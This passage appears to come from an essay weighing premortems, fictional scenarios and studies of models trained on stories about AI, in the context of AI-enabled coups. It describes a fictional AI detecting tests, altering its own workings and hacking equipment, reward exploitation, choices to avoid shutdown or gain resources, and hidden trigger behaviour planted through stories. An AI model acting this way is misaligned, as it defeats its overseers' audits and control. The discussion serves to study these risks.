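In a premortem, a leader asks the team to imagine that its project has failed spectacularly. Each person works alone to list possible causes, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. The team then shares the causes and strengthens the plan. Scrutinising a scenario is similar, except that a scenario follows one path to failure in depth while a premortem collects many.

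Later experiments tested the whole procedure. In one that Collins summarises, 178 students judged a lockdown plan for a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its disadvantages did. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a plan for dealing with a security breach at their university. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, and the effect was large (0.81 standard deviations).

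Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Becoming less confident that a plan will work means becoming more confident that it will fail, so these experiments may show the same effect as Carroll's, put to a more useful purpose. A company that is sure its controls would stop its own chief executive is probably too confident, but a reader who already expects a coup may not need another scenario.

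The best evidence that a premortem finds real problems comes from a 2016 study of 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The researchers took the plan from a real project, so they knew which surprises had occurred. An expert panel judged the answers without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did, and they were better at spotting the surprises from the real project.

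Other methods of looking for failure may work nearly as well as a premortem. In the thesis *Improving Planning*, 52 army cadets made fewer fouls in field exercises with a premortem than with a standard military method, and took no longer. But when 72 people evaluated a plan for an engineering task, the premortem produced no more reasons than asking for the worst case. It did produce more in a further experiment with 82 people and a more complex plan.

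*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing were less overconfident than those who imagined succeeding, but they were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck, and no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

An AI company could fall into the same habit. Its staff might imagine a disaster and blame Chinese spies or a ruthless president, while overlooking the permissions they had given their own chief executive. Kastner avoids this mistake. In his plot, the company head pretends to be investigating spies, and compliant employees give him the remaining access he needs. The company could have prevented this by requiring several people to approve such access, but it had neglected security because it didn't want to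 slow down.

### Evidence from fiction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had already asked in *Conjunction Fallacy* how many details people's favourite futurists add to their predictions. In another essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he objected to people who discuss AI by citing *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if the films were historical cases.

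Evidence for a claim is something we would be more likely to observe if the claim were true. A studio will make a film about rebellious machines whether or not real machines would rebel, as long as people buy tickets. The writers choose every event for drama, so even a thousand such films wouldn't be a sample of possible futures. Yudkowsky also thought a film could mislead people who know it is fiction, because they start by asking whether the future will be like *The Terminator* and then adjust their answer a little, instead of starting with a much wider range of possibilities.

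Researchers' scenarios differ in one respect, which is that their writers try to choose what is plausible. A forecaster's honest best guess is some evidence if the forecaster has a good record. But the evidence is the forecaster's judgement and reasons, and presenting them as a story with a memo, a vote and a frightened president, rather than as a list, makes them no stronger. Kastner assumed that the company head in his story wants to be a dictator to explore what would follow, so the story is not evidence of how many company heads want that.

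This argument still leaves two uses for stories. First, a story can show that a route to power is coherent. Suppose a company claims that nobody could secretly retrain its AI because automated monitors watch every training run. Kastner describes somebody with both the authority and a pretext to switch the monitors off. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute the company's claim. Despite their warnings, Tversky and Kahneman also accepted that scenarios can establish that an outcome is feasible.

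The other use of a scenario is to find a gap in a plan. The example in which a company charged a million dollars an hour exposed one in Cotra's rule about selling internal models. The gap exists even if no company would ever exploit it. But closing it may be a poor use of money if exploitation is very unlikely, and we can't tell from the story how likely it is.

Neither use gives a reason to raise the probability of the route, except for someone who had thought it impossible. That person must now put the probability above zero, but how far above depends on facts outside Kastner's story, such as how many people at a real company can disable its monitors and whether anyone would be told.

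It is also easier to claim that a scenario is coherent than to show it. When rival companies test the AI in Kastner's story, it recognises the tests, changes its own internal workings and hacks the equipment. These steps fit together if the AI is capable enough, but no one knows how an AI would change its own workings. A reader can accept that step as an assumption, but it doesn't demonstrate a weakness in auditing.

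### Stories that reached people in power

In June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager looking for computer games connects by telephone to an American military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked his top general, John Vessey, a few days later whether something like this could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months after the screening, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

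The film was influential but only partly accurate. Its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer security expert at RAND, who told them that outsiders could plausibly get into a military computer through a connection left open for people working from home. Ware had been warning about such weaknesses since 1967. The film's other main idea, a computer that can't tell a game from a war and tries to launch the missiles itself, had much less support. In response to Reagan's question, his officials separated the two ideas by investigating actual computers before they wrote a policy.

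Frightening stories can increase government power, even when people hope they will limit it. The directive, which a story about a machine with too much control had prompted, gave the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, a large role in protecting computers outside the armed forces. Many in Congress thought this went too far, and in 1987 Congress passed a law giving a civilian agency responsibility for most unclassified federal systems. A president who had read Kastner's story could similarly use it to justify taking over the AI companies.

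Fear of an AI dictatorship also affected how OpenAI's founders dealt with one another. Emails released in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman show the founders arguing in 2017 about who would control the organisation. Musk had worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Ilya Sutskever, another founder, shared that worry and had the same worry about Musk. He argued to Musk against any structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to", since they could design one that made this impossible. The AI Futures Project thinks OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit partly to reduce this risk.

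The emails show that the idea mattered to people making decisions, but not that it came from any particular story. They are also no evidence that Hassabis would have become a dictator. The founders' fear may even have helped make that less likely. They started a competitor to DeepMind, and close competition is now one of the main obstacles to a takeover by a single company, though it has probably also made the race faster. It would be unfair to call their worry mistaken only because what they tried to prevent hasn't happened.

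*AI 2027* reached a much larger audience of millions of readers, including the American vice president, JD Vance, who mentioned it in a New York Times interview in May 2025. When the interviewer asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The same fear leads the committee in the story to keep using Agent-4. A scenario that warns about an AI race can therefore leave readers more worried about losing that race.

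The story kept gaining readers while real progress fell behind its timetable, so its popularity doesn't show that it was accurate. Its influence on policy is also hard to establish. To show that it changed a decision, a historian would need to find an official who planned one thing before reading it and did another afterwards, with no better explanation for the change. Reagan's question to Vessey comes close to meeting that test. Vance's remark shows only that he had read the story and was thinking about the problem.

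### When AI systems learn from the stories

Language models, as well as people, learn from stories about AI misbehaving, and some researchers worry that the models will learn to behave the same way.

In an early test of this idea, published in January 2025, Anthropic researchers trained models on invented documents that described Claude exploiting flaws in how its work was scored. The models became somewhat more inclined to exploit such flaws. Further training, similar to what Anthropic uses for its products, then removed the most serious cases.

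In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small model (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch, changing only what the training text contained about AI. In two versions, about 1% of the text was artificial documents, including stories, news articles and research papers, about AIs in difficult situations. The AIs behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

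Each of the test's 4,174 questions offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The misaligned action would help an AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or protect its own goals. Another AI wrote the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one question, based on Agent-4's design of Agent-5, the model had to choose whether to make its successor follow the official rules or the model's own values. The researchers wrote documents about the situations in some of the questions and held back the other questions.

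| What the model learned from | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad behaviour raised the model's misaligned choices by only six percentage points on situations that appeared thousands of times in its training, and had no effect on the held-back questions. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter took out more than 9% of the main training text, including ordinary news and technical research as well as science fiction, so we can't tell from this result how much of the harm came from stories.

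The benefit of good examples was much larger, and it extended to the held-back questions. It also lasted after Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When the models were then told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. The good examples lowered average performance on ordinary tests of ability by at most four percentage points.

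After the same further training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. But in their other experiments, some ways of adding such documents made models worse even after further training, so the benefit depends on how the documents are added.

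These figures don't give a writer much reason to leave a scenario unpublished. The documents added in the main stage of training came to about 5 billion tokens, the pieces of words that models read. A 50,000-word story is perhaps 65,000 tokens, so it would take more than 75,000 such stories to match that amount. A famous scenario also generates commentary, but probably not on that scale. A small model choosing between two written options may also behave differently from a large one working as an agent.

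The effect isn't limited to stories about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained on 6,000 stories about human characters. The AI assistant took on traits from the characters it resembled, including misaligned behaviour that appeared only after a trigger. In a harmless example, helpful characters respond to the trigger by talking about bees, and dismissive ones by talking about crows. A model that has learned to be a helpful assistant then responds to the trigger by talking about bees. The assistant also did things no character had done, turning a character's negative body language into an openly stated choice.

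The experiment used a high concentration of specially written stories, and the researchers leave more realistic training to future work. For AI-enabled coups, the result may matter more as a method of planting hidden behaviour than as a warning about novels. A secret loyalty could take the form of a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. If somebody could plant it with stories about people, an auditor who searched the training data for documents about AI or the company head might find nothing suspicious.

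### A checklist for readers and writers

1. **Write down the probability of the outcome first.** If it has risen by the end of the story, name the fact that justifies the change. Carroll's students changed their predictions after learning nothing new.
2. **Count futures out of 1,000.** Give the outcome a number before dividing it among the routes, and never give one route more than the outcome. Professional forecasters made this mistake about Poland, and people make it less often when they count cases.
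3. **Make all the outcomes add up to 100%.** Include the dull future in which nobody takes power. The totals of Tetlock's experts came to more than that after they had worked through several scenarios.
4. **Assume the safeguard has failed and list the reasons.** Then judge each reason separately, because Mitchell and her colleagues found that people gave more reasons but didn't test whether they were better.
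5. **Find something that the people responsible could have done differently.** Gandhi's participants tended to blame outside forces when they imagined failing.
6. **Before basing a policy on the story, have an expert check the step that matters.** Reagan asked whether the break-in in *WarGames* was possible, and his officials examined real computers.
7. **Include AIs that behave well under pressure.** In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples did much more to improve a model than adding bad ones did to harm it.
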